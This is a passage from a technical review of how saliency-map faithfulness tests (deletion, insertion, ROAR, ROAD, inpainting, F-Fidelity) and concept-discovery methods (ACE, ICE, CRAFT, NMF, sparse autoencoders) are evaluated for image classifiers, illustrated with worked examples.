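The subtraction also doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline. In the two-pixel model with a baseline of zeros, ranking pixel 2 first gives a gain of 0.25 and ranking pixel 1 first gives −0.25. With the baseline (0.1, 0.8), the gains are −0.05 and 0.05, so the preferred order reverses. *Back to the Baseline* reports the same problem in real networks, where the rankings of 12 methods by symmetric relevance gain changed across 10 baselines. The researchers think Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because they had not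 tried the baselines that remove the most information.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, estimate how familiar each altered image is and multiply the class probability by that estimate. The estimate is 1 if the image resembles some class at least as closely as the original does, 0 if it resembles no class more closely than a plain grey image does, and in between otherwise. They designed this correction for networks that are too confident about strange images, such as a digit classifier that was 91 per cent confident about pure noise. The correction suits the insertion test, where a strange image might score too high. In a deletion test, it lowers the score further when the image is strange, so it could add to the error.

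### Training a new network on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues concluded from their 90 per cent experiment that testers should retrain. Their method is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
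4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the map.

Since the new network has been trained on images with gaps, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the retraining takes a lot of computation. Testing 18 ways of making maps on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs required 540 altered versions of the three collections, with five networks trained on each.

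With retraining, removing the pixels ranked highest by any of three popular methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Their maps did no better than an edge detector, and SmoothGrad also did worse than random. Only two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Without retraining, the first three methods had all appeared to work.

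However, ROAR tests a newly trained network instead of the one that made the predictions. Suppose the lesion classifier relies on the ruler and a map correctly highlights it. ROAR removes the ruler from every photograph and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the ragged border. If accuracy hardly falls, the correct map gets a poor score, because the test has measured whether the photographs contain other clues to malignancy.

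An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use in ROAR's favour shows the same confusion. They generated 16 features as follows:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends only on z, and a is zero for all but the first four features, so only those four carry information about the label. A ranking that put the other 12 first looked good without retraining. With ROAR's retraining, accuracy stayed level until those 12 were gone, and the researchers took this as the correct result for the "worst possible" ranking. But all 16 features also contain the noise η, and the least-squares model they fitted can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Deleting the 12 therefore harms the original model, so the ranking is the worst possible description of the data but not of the model.

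Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different network and that duplicated information can hide a feature's importance. They suggest testing at several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. This helps reveal duplicates but doesn't show which copy the original network used.

### The shape of the gap gives away the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. If a black bar replaces the ruler in every photograph that had one, the new classifier can learn that a black bar means malignant, because the bar's outline carries the same information as the ruler.

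One experiment trained a network only on deletion masks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The masks mark the deleted positions and contain no picture. Using masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for a network trained on the full photographs.

They explain the leak with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then:

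I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The last is the information the mask would add for someone who already had the altered image. If every gap is the same flat colour, anyone can work out the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

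This unfairly penalises maps that follow the shape of an object. It may partly explain why the basic methods scored so poorly in ROAR, since Hooker and colleagues also filled the gaps with a flat colour, but Rong and colleagues didn't repeat the ImageNet experiments. A network that hasn't been retrained is less affected because it hasn't learned what the gaps mean, though it may still classify a gap as an object.

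### Filling the gaps less visibly

Rong and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAD, for "remove and debias". It fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each neighbour directly above, below or beside it and 1/12 to each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise to make the filled pixels harder to spot.

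The researchers ranked eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10 once for each way of filling the gaps, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Flat colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
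| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When deleted pixels were filled with a flat colour, the two deletion orders gave unrelated rankings. Smoothed Integrated Gradients, for example, came last among four related methods in one order and first in the other. With ROAD's filling, it came first in both. Retraining also made so little difference that the researchers dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

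These are large improvements in consistency, but consistent tests can still share an error. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar (their correlation in CIFAR-10 is 0.89), so filling in a single deleted pixel from its neighbours nearly restores it. Deleting a map's top-ranked pixels therefore removes less information when they are scattered across the image than when they form a solid block. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD, as one would expect if clumped pixels have an advantage.

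The filling can also restore evidence over larger areas. If the lesion classifier relies on the mole's dark colour and the tester deletes the middle of the mole, ROAD fills the hole with the dark colour around it. The malignant score then barely changes, even though the map correctly marked the middle as important.

### Inpainting

Inpainting models fill the gap with plausible new content instead of an average. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) uses one in LIME to replace the flat colour that normally covers hidden regions. The paper uses inpainting to make explanations, but a deletion test that used it would face the same difficulties.

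They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a classifier's internal features for real and altered images. Lower is better. Images altered with LIME's flat colours scored 30.5, which was better than the 56.5 for an older inpainter but worse than the 6.7 for the newer LaMa model. LaMa's low score doesn't show that it removed any information, because unchanged images would also score very well.

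This happened with some of their images. In a photograph of rose hips, a thin fringe of red remained around the hidden region, and LaMa used it to paint the rose hips back in. Extending each hidden region a few pixels beyond its border removed the fringe, and LaMa then painted background. In their examples, the classifier's confidence fell sharply once the object was gone.

Inpainting improved the explanations modestly. Lindl and colleagues scored maps by cropping the image to the highlighted area and checking whether the classifier still recognised it. Lower scores were better. Over 100 images, LaMa with a three-pixel extension averaged −1.82 and ordinary LIME −1.63, a gap of about a third of the typical spread between images. An eight-pixel extension did worse than no extension. The inpainted explanations also varied slightly more between runs and took about 12 seconds each instead of 4.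 LaMa learned from pictures of places and celebrity faces, so a hospital would probably need to train its own inpainter for X-rays.

*Back to the Baseline* raises an objection that applies even to a perfect inpainter. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, the tester deletes it, and the inpainter uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The score stays high, so the faithful map fails the test. If the tester deletes the dog instead, the inpainter may fill that space with snow as well, which adds to the evidence for "husky". Inpainting works best when the model relies on the object and ignores its surroundings, but a tester cannot assume this because the map is meant to show what the model relies on.

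Inpainting would suit the lesion photograph better if the inpainter replaced the ruler with plain skin. But an inpainter trained on the same clinic's photographs might paint the ruler back in, having learned that rulers appear beside suspicious moles. The tester should at least check what the filled images contain. Qiu and colleagues add that a picture can look natural to a person and still be out of distribution for the network.

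### Teaching the network to expect gaps

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) returned to training, but with random gaps in the images instead of masks based on the saliency maps. The shape of a gap therefore gives no information about the class. They fine-tuned one copy of the classifier and used it to test every saliency method, which takes far less compute than ROAR.

The tester removes a random selection of the highest-ranked pixels, but never a larger share of the image than was removed from the copy's training images. Suppose the training gaps covered at most 10 per cent of a 224 × 224 photograph, or 5,017 pixels. If a map highlights 20,000 pixels and the tester wants to remove half of them, the limit allows only about a quarter of them to be removed. For a second measurement, the tester removes low-ranked pixels under the same limit.

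To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the output of existing explanation methods, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. The ordinary test without fine-tuning sometimes scored random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. This is a good way to examine a test, although it assumes that the original explanations were faithful. It also provides little evidence about how the test handles maps that are systematically wrong, such as one that always highlights the mole.

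Hooker and colleagues' retrained network did well with only a tenth of the pixels left, so with the limit on removal, deleting a random quarter of a highlighted region may take away very little information. Removing whole patches should work better than removing single pixels. F-Fidelity also tests a fine-tuned copy of the network, which may use different features from the original.

Developers could avoid this last problem by training the classifier on images with random gaps from the start and using that classifier in practice. Jain and colleagues showed that this is feasible by training a ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed at random. It kept its original answers much more often as patches disappeared. This approach doesn't help a tester who has to examine a finished model.

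### Leaving patches out altogether

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the whole image, so every position must contain some value. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch and its position. Its layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can delete part of an image by dropping that part's tokens, without choosing a baseline to replace them.

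Jain and colleagues found that dropping the tokens for the removed patches eliminated most of the bias. With half of the patches removed, a small vision transformer's predictions were still spread fairly evenly across the classes, while ResNet-50's were concentrated in classes such as "maze" and "carton". When the transformer's prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples, in which transformers with dropped tokens classified images correctly and ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions.

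The deletion test also began to distinguish between maps. Deletions guided by the transformer's own LIME maps changed its answers fastest, followed by deletions guided by maps from a second transformer of the same design with different random starting weights. Deletions guided by random maps or maps made for the ResNet changed few answers. A working test of faithfulness should give this result, because a map made for one network should not explain another equally well.

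The finding that deletion rankings on a vision transformer are unstable doesn't contradict this, because *Back to the Baseline* replaced pixels with baselines there and didn't drop tokens. Dropping tokens also has limits. A 224 × 224 photograph has only 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so deleting a thin ruler also deletes some of the skin on either side. If the hospital's classifier is a convolutional network, the tester can't switch to a transformer, because the result would describe a different model.

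## Do different tests agree on which explanation is best?

Different tests often disagree on which explanation is best, even when the testers remove pixels in the same way. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the tests check different claims about the model, but some comes from flaws in the tests, and it can be hard to tell which is which.

### Only the order of the pixels counts

The deletion and insertion tests use a map only to decide the order in which to change pixels. To show what this leaves out, Gomez and colleagues took a map made by Score-CAM, a relative of GradCAM that doesn't use gradients, multiplied its values by a constant and applied the softmax formula. Larger constants concentrate the map on a smaller area but don't change the order of the pixels. The four maps they show look very different but have the same deletion and insertion scores.

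They proposed deletion correlation to take the saliency values into account. The tester runs the deletion test and records how much the score falls at each step, vₖ = hₖ₋₁ − hₖ, where hₖ is the score after step k. The measure is the linear correlation between these falls and the saliency values of the areas removed. Insertion correlation does the same with the rises in an insertion test.

In the lesion example, deleting patches A, B, C and D in that order lowers the score by 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Here are three maps that rank the patches in this order:

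| Values for A, B, C, D | Deletion area | Deletion correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The first map is what Gomez and colleagues call perfectly calibrated, meaning that the ratio of any two values equals the ratio of their effects on the score. The second map makes the ruler look hardly more important than the mole, and the new measure gives it a lower score for this. The third makes the ruler look hardly more important than plain skin, yet it still scores 0.93. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation, so the measure is looser than the definition it is meant to capture.

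In tests on bird photographs with a ResNet50, six explanation methods had deletion correlations between 0.31 and 0.57. Their insertion correlations were between −0.12 and −0.04, which the researchers describe as no better than random values. The positive deletion correlations may partly result from the procedure, because the saliency values always decrease from step to step. If the first few deletions cause most of the drop in the classifier's score regardless of what they remove, any map will get a positive correlation. The table doesn't include a random map, which would have shown how large this effect is.

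The table also shows how little the measures agree. Of the six methods, GradCAM++ did best on deletion, Score-CAM on insertion and RISE on deletion correlation.

### How consistent are the tests?

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it should and reliable if it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) argued that nobody can check the validity of a faithfulness test directly, because that would require knowing the correct maps. They instead checked reliability, which a valid test must also have. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses two of their checks and repeats the warning that a reliable test may still be invalid.

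In their analogy, the network is the person being examined, the saliency methods are a set of psychological tests, and each image is a rater. They asked three questions:

- Do different images rank the saliency methods in the same order? They measured this with Krippendorff's α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random.
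- If an image gets a high score with one saliency method, does it also get a high score with the others?
- Do different metrics agree about maps made by the same method?

One study applied four saliency methods and an edge detector to a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and scored the resulting maps with several metrics. One was the AOPC, computed by removing either the most or the least salient pixels first. Another was the correlation between each pixel's saliency and the fall in the network's score when that pixel alone was altered. The study found that the metrics could be unreliable for individual maps and that they measured different kinds of faithfulness. It covered only one network and one dataset of tiny images, but unreliability on individual maps matters in practice because a dermatologist looking at one map can learn little about it from a method's average score over thousands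 of images.

Low agreement between images doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed, however, because GradCAM may really be more faithful than RISE on some images and less faithful on others.

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, ran similar checks on ImageNet photographs with eight explanation methods. Different settings of the same test agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. Insertion and deletion conflicted, with correlations of −0.64 to −0.72 after the researchers reversed one scale so that higher was better on both. They concluded that the two tests reflect opposite notions of a good explanation.

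That conclusion is probably too strong. The correlations compare images within each method, and the network is more confident about some images than others. A higher starting score raises the area under both curves, so a photograph that the network classifies confidently tends to score well on insertion and badly on deletion, regardless of the map. The researchers also tracked the correct class, which the ResNet-50 did not rank first for about a quarter of the photographs. Rescaling each curve, as Martino and Tschiatschek do, would remove much of this effect. The same differences in confidence may have inflated the agreement between settings.

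Another of their experiments is more convincing. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad produce speckled maps, so the researchers blurred these maps and ran the tests again. The insertion scores improved considerably and the deletion scores got slightly worse. On ROAD, where lower is better here, SmoothGrad went from 0.447 to 0.185, which moved it from last place among the eight methods to third. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so these tests partly reward a map's texture. (The paper's text describes gradient-based methods as doing well on ROAD, but its table shows them doing worst.)

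Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared how 14 metrics rank the explanation methods themselves. They tested nine real methods and three dummies: a random map, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with one. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ, which without ties is:

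τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 0.9 means that 95 per cent of the pairs are in the same order. Two measures of a map's complexity had a τ of at least 0.94 in every setting, but no two of the six faithfulness metrics agreed significantly in every setting. Changing the baseline also reordered the methods, and for the deletion test τ between some pairs of baselines fell below 0.2. This is compatible with the high agreement that Vandersmissen and Oramas found between settings, because the ranking of images can stay the same while the ranking of methods changes.

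The most worrying result was that none of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummy explanations (a central blob, an edge detector and a random map) badly. The blob and the edge detector may deserve a good rank, since both can pick out part of the object. The random map does not, but the deletion test still ranked it well on the ResNet-50. This is probably because scattered black pixels disrupt the network across the whole image, while deleting by a good map removes one compact region and leaves the rest intact. The study did not include the insertion test.

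### Two sound tests can give opposite rankings

Shanklin and colleagues argue that disagreement would remain even if every test worked perfectly. They describe a test of faithfulness as three choices:

1. Which altered inputs does the tester compare with the original? The deletion test hides the top-ranked features, and the insertion test hides everything else.
2. What counts as a favourable response? It could be a large fall in the score, a high remaining score, or a change that matches the one the map predicts.
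3. How does the tester combine the results? Most tests take an average, but some take a correlation.

They prove that these choices matter with a model of four features, which could be four patches of an image. The model's score is 20 when all four are visible. Three maps each name two patches as the most important:

| Top two patches | Score with only those two visible | Fall in score when those two are hidden |
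|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 14 |

The first map wins if the tester keeps the top two patches, and the second wins if the tester hides them. The third comes last in both tests, but the value it gives each patch (12, 3, 2 and 1) is exactly how far the score falls when that patch alone is hidden. A test that compares predicted with actual falls for single patches would therefore rank it first. Every number in this example is exact, so the rankings differ because the maps measure different things, not because of noise.

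Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the intended use has to justify the choice of test. An auditor who wants to know whether the diagnosis depends on the ruler in the image should hide the ruler. To learn whether the ruler alone is enough to produce the diagnosis, the auditor should hide everything else.

They contrast this with the view of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". The evidence partly supports both views. Insertion and deletion scores may differ because they address two legitimate questions, but when a random map outranks real explanations on the deletion test, the result answers neither question. The choice of baseline is harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether it is part of defining the question or a source of measurement error.

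The intended use may not settle the choice either. The researchers' own case study concerns the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score but neither adds anything alone, while two other factors add 3 and 2.5 points separately. A method that splits the joint effect equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the other two. But correcting either of the unlisted factors would help the applicant most, because it would remove all 4 points. The researchers conclude that the purpose of the notice counts against the equal split but doesn't provide a rule to replace it. A developer could therefore easily justify whichever test favours their method, so testers should choose one before seeing the results.

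### Explainers trained to do well on the tests

If the deletion and insertion scores define a good map, one could train a network to produce maps that score well. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, did this. Their explainer takes an image and a class and outputs a map, and training minimises:

loss = deletion area − insertion area + a small penalty for isolated bright pixels

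For training, small changes in the map must cause small changes in the loss, but the two areas change only when pixels swap places in the ranking. The researchers therefore replaced sorting with a smooth approximation that allows a region to be partly deleted.

The paper argues that other methods rely on rules of thumb about importance, while its explainer learns from how the model responds to changes in the image. Once trained, the explainer takes 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 13.6 seconds for Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), which optimises the scores separately for each image. On a vision transformer, the explainer's deletion area was 0.138, slightly better than the 0.142 of TIS, a method that drops subsets of the transformer's tokens. TIS did better on insertion, with 0.638 to the explainer's 0.611. The explainer overtook TIS after three further training steps on each test image,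 but those steps optimise the same quantities that the test measures.

A high score normally counts as evidence because the method was not directly optimised for it. If the explainer was trained on the score, a high score mostly shows that the training worked. Replacing the chosen pixels with black, grey or blur does still lower the model's class score, but the explainer may have found pixels whose removal confuses the network, as Fong and Vedaldi's early masks did. Schinagl and colleagues recognise this risk. During training they delete whole regions instead of single pixels, and they vary the size and position of the regions at random. They also describe the two metrics as proxies with known shortcomings.

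In their comparisons, the ranking of explainers changed with the test settings. They averaged their main results over three baselines and 50,000 images. They also ran MDA's own protocol, which uses 5,000 images that the network classifies confidently and starts the insertion test from a blur adapted to each image. On insertion, MDA scored lower than TIS in the main test (0.611 against 0.638) but higher under its own protocol (0.856 against 0.761). The new explainer also trailed TIS in the main test and beat it under MDA's protocol.

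Tests not used to train the explainer should provide better evidence. The explainer beat three rivals on ROAD, but ROAD is a form of deletion test. It also came close to MDA at outlining objects, although this shows only that the maps are plausible. An explainer trained for one transformer also worked fairly well on another, which the researchers present as an advantage. This result could mean that the two networks use the same evidence, or that the explainer has learned where objects of each class usually have their distinctive parts. When the researchers altered the network so that it relied on a planted white circle, the explainer highlighted the circle only after further training on the altered network.

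### Checks against known answers

Yona and Greenfeld's joined photographs had known answers, which can be used to judge both maps and tests. *FunnyBirds* (2023) applies the same idea to 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the designers ensured that removing a part never turns one species into another. The software records which pixels belong to each part.

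This avoids some of the problems with deleting pixels from a photograph. The tester can generate the same bird without its beak, so no black rectangle is left to distort the network's output. A beakless bird may still be unusual input for a network trained only on complete birds. People also recognise the parts, so the tester can check whether a map gives the beak more weight than the tail.

A network may not use every part that distinguishes a species. If the beak and the tail each identify a species, the network may learn only the beak, and a faithful map should then not highlight the tail. The tester therefore still has to remove each part and measure the change in the network's score. Synthetic images make that measurement cleaner, and they can show when a method highlights parts whose removal has no effect.

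It is less clear how far the results apply to photographs. Vandersmissen and Oramas consider testing against known answers the most accurate way to evaluate explanations, but they warn that datasets with known answers are usually simpler than natural images and often depend on human ideas of what is relevant. A real lesion has no list of separate parts, and its colour, texture and outline overlap. Tomsett and colleagues tried this approach in early experiments on images generated by simple rules. They could obtain correct maps only for very simple models, and the results did not match what they later found with more complex models and images.

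## How are concepts found in a model without human labels?

*FunnyBirds* uses artificial birds, so a complete list of each bird's parts is available. For real photographs, concept discovery tries to extract such a list from the network's activations.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) show in *CRAFT* what concepts can add to a saliency map. A ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The saliency map marked the region that mattered but didn't explain the mistake. Their method, also called CRAFT, traced the answer to two concepts: dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and the ski trousers that people wear to clear snow from a driveway.

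An older method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), was published by Kim and colleagues in 2018. People first collect example images of a concept, such as rulers, and TCAV then finds the direction in the model's activations that separates them from random images. It can only check for concepts that somebody has thought of, whereas concept discovery might find a ruler that nobody had noticed.

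Discovery methods look for patterns across many neurons because most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *ESSI* (2026) describes readable neurons, such as those in early layers that respond to stripes at a particular angle, as the exception.

### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, automated the collection of examples. They applied their method, ACE, to an Inception-v3 network and 100 ImageNet classes. For each class it runs as follows:

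1. Take 50 training images and cut each one into segments of similar colour, once into 15 segments, once into 50 and once into 80. Coarse segments tend to contain objects, and fine ones textures.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the empty space with grey, and record the activations in a late layer.
3. Group the segments by k-means clustering, which places 25 centres among the activations and assigns each segment to the nearest one.
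4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few images.
5. Estimate how important each remaining cluster is to the class, using its segments as the examples for TCAV.

For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers then looked at 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. Someone using TCAV alone would have had to think of jerseys before testing whether they mattered.

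ACE discards most of the segments it creates. Fifty images with 145 segments each give about 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000. The grey filler is also a baseline, so it has the same problems as baselines in deletion tests. Some concepts also look like duplicates. ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network represents them differently.

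### Factorising the activations

Clustering assigns each segment to one concept, but a piece of the lesion photograph may contain both the ragged border and the ruler. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows for such mixtures. It approximates a table of activations A by the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative number in U or W

The matrix A has one row for each piece of an image and one column for each neuron. Each column of W is a concept, written as a pattern of activation across the neurons. The weights in U give the amount of each concept in each piece. An algorithm searches for the U and W that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², half the sum of the squared errors over all entries.

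Suppose the lesion classifier had only three neurons in the layer. Two concepts, (2, 1, 0) for the border and (0, 1, 3) for the ruler, would then account for these three pieces exactly:

| Piece of the photograph | Activations | Weight of border | Weight of ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border only | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Ruler only | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Border and ruler | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The middle neuron responds to both concepts, so they can't be identified by looking at one neuron at a time. K-means with two clusters would group the last two pieces around a centre at (1, 1.5, 3), which combines the ruler concept with half of the border concept.

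Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE, a method of this kind, in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. A late layer of a convolutional network is a grid of positions, each with its own list of activations, and ICE makes each list a row of A. The weights for one concept then form a coarse heat map of where it occurs. ICE can also feed the reconstruction UWᵀ into the rest of the network and measure how much the predictions change, which ACE cannot do. With 30 or more concepts, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 per cent.

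CRAFT uses random rectangular crops, which need no grey filler. Many networks are trained on crops, so these should be fairly similar to their training inputs. CRAFT also starts from the images that the model assigned to a class, correctly or not. For the lesion classifier, these would include harmless moles that it classified as malignant because of a ruler in the image.

CRAFT averages the activations over all positions before factorising them. Fel, Picard and colleagues justify this by saying that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This claim is hard to reconcile with how ICE is computed, since all positions go into one table with no record of where each row came from.

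### Splitting a concept and locating it

The last layers of a classifier group together everything that belongs to one class, so several patterns can end up in a single concept that is hard to interpret. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops with the highest weight for that concept, computes their activations in an earlier layer, and factorises those activations into sub-concepts. A user can then split the sub-concepts again.

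CRAFT also makes a map for each concept, showing which pixels raise that concept's weight. A gradient-based map needs to know how the weight changes with the activations, but there is no simple formula for this. For a new image x with activations g(x), the weights u are the solution of a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖² over all u with no negative entries

The weights u have to satisfy certain equations. If the activations shift slightly, the weights must shift in a way that keeps those equations true. Implicit differentiation uses this requirement to calculate how fast the weights change with the activations, and an ordinary backward pass through the network then extends the result to the pixels. Perturbation-based methods can avoid derivatives by covering part of the image and solving for u again.

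These maps come from the same methods, such as GradCAM, as other saliency maps, so they can be unfaithful in the same ways. Even when a concept is real, its map may mark the wrong part of the image.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to compress and rebuild the activations of a larger one. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write it as two steps:

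z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b)) and x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

Here x is the list of activations, z the list of concept weights and x̂ the reconstruction. In the basic version, σ sets negative values to zero. Each row of W_dec is a concept, and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Newer versions enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the K largest weights for each input, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each concept, and Matryoshka autoencoders learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

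The list of concepts, called a dictionary, usually has more entries than the network has neurons, because networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the patterns for different concepts overlap. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives the usual range as two to over a hundred times the number of neurons.

Sparse autoencoders learn from small batches of data, so they can handle far more activations than NMF. They also work on networks whose activations can be negative, where plain NMF doesn't apply. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared them with modified forms of NMF on four large vision models. With the same number of active concepts, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately, although training an autoencoder twice on the same data could produce quite different dictionaries.

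The sparsity penalty can also merge concepts that should be separate. In the three-neuron example, suppose every concept has length 1. Describing the piece with both border and ruler then takes weights of 2.24 and 3.16, a total of 5.40. A single concept that points in the direction of the mixture needs a weight of only 4.12. If rulers mostly appear beside ragged borders and the dictionary has room for another concept, the autoencoder can lower its loss by learning "ragged border with ruler" as one concept. That would make it harder to find out whether the classifier relies on the ruler.

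Klotz and colleagues list this merging among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. They also list splitting, where one concept is spread across several units, and absorption, where the unit for a general concept fails to respond in cases that a more specialised unit has taken over.

Another weakness is the encoder, which computes all the weights in a single pass. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error on artificial activations built from known concepts. With 3,072 concepts, a basic autoencoder recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but its weights had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true weights. Keeping the dictionary and solving for each sample's weights separately raised the correlation to 0.98. With 12,288 concepts, the directions were mostly wrong, with an average cosine similarity of 0.37,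 and solving for the weights separately hardly helped.

Choi and colleagues therefore dropped the encoder and solved for the weights throughout training. This recovered the concepts almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. They acknowledge that nobody knows which of those settings most resembles a real network.

### What the methods have in common

All these methods write an activation as a weighted sum of dictionary elements:

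a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_k v_k

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that each concept extraction method minimises the same reconstruction error under its own constraint. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also describes the methods as ones that "only differ in their constraints", and applies the same formulation to models trained on human-labelled concepts.

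| Method | Constraint | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | One weight is 1 and the rest are 0 | Reconstructions stay close to real activations | No mixtures of concepts |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions at right angles, weights of either sign | Smallest error for a given number of directions | Directions are hard to interpret |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative numbers | Concepts add up like parts | Needs non-negative activations |
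| Sparse autoencoder | Few active weights, computed by an encoder | Large dictionaries and large datasets | Inaccurate weights, merged or split concepts |

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the directions found are meaningful. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues tried PCA in ICE as an alternative to NMF. In its simplest form, without first subtracting the average, PCA also reconstructs the three pieces of the lesion photograph exactly. Its two directions are (0.41, 0.47, 0.79) and (0.81, 0.22, −0.55), and the ruler is 2.82 times the first minus 1.43 times the second, but neither direction corresponds to anything in the photograph.

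Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity on the last layer of a ResNet50. The relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. PCA set none of the weights to zero, while NMF set 44 per cent to zero and k-means 95 per cent. NMF is a reasonable compromise here, as the researchers conclude, because its error is only slightly higher than PCA's and it describes each image with many fewer nonzero weights.

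The weighted sum also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a concept is a direction. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, suggests that activations are mixtures of landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals or brown among colours. A concept would then be a region around a landmark, which a single direction would describe poorly. The same study found activity that tracks illumination and motion blur. ACE would probably miss these because it looks for concepts in segments cut out of the image.

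### How a concept gets its name

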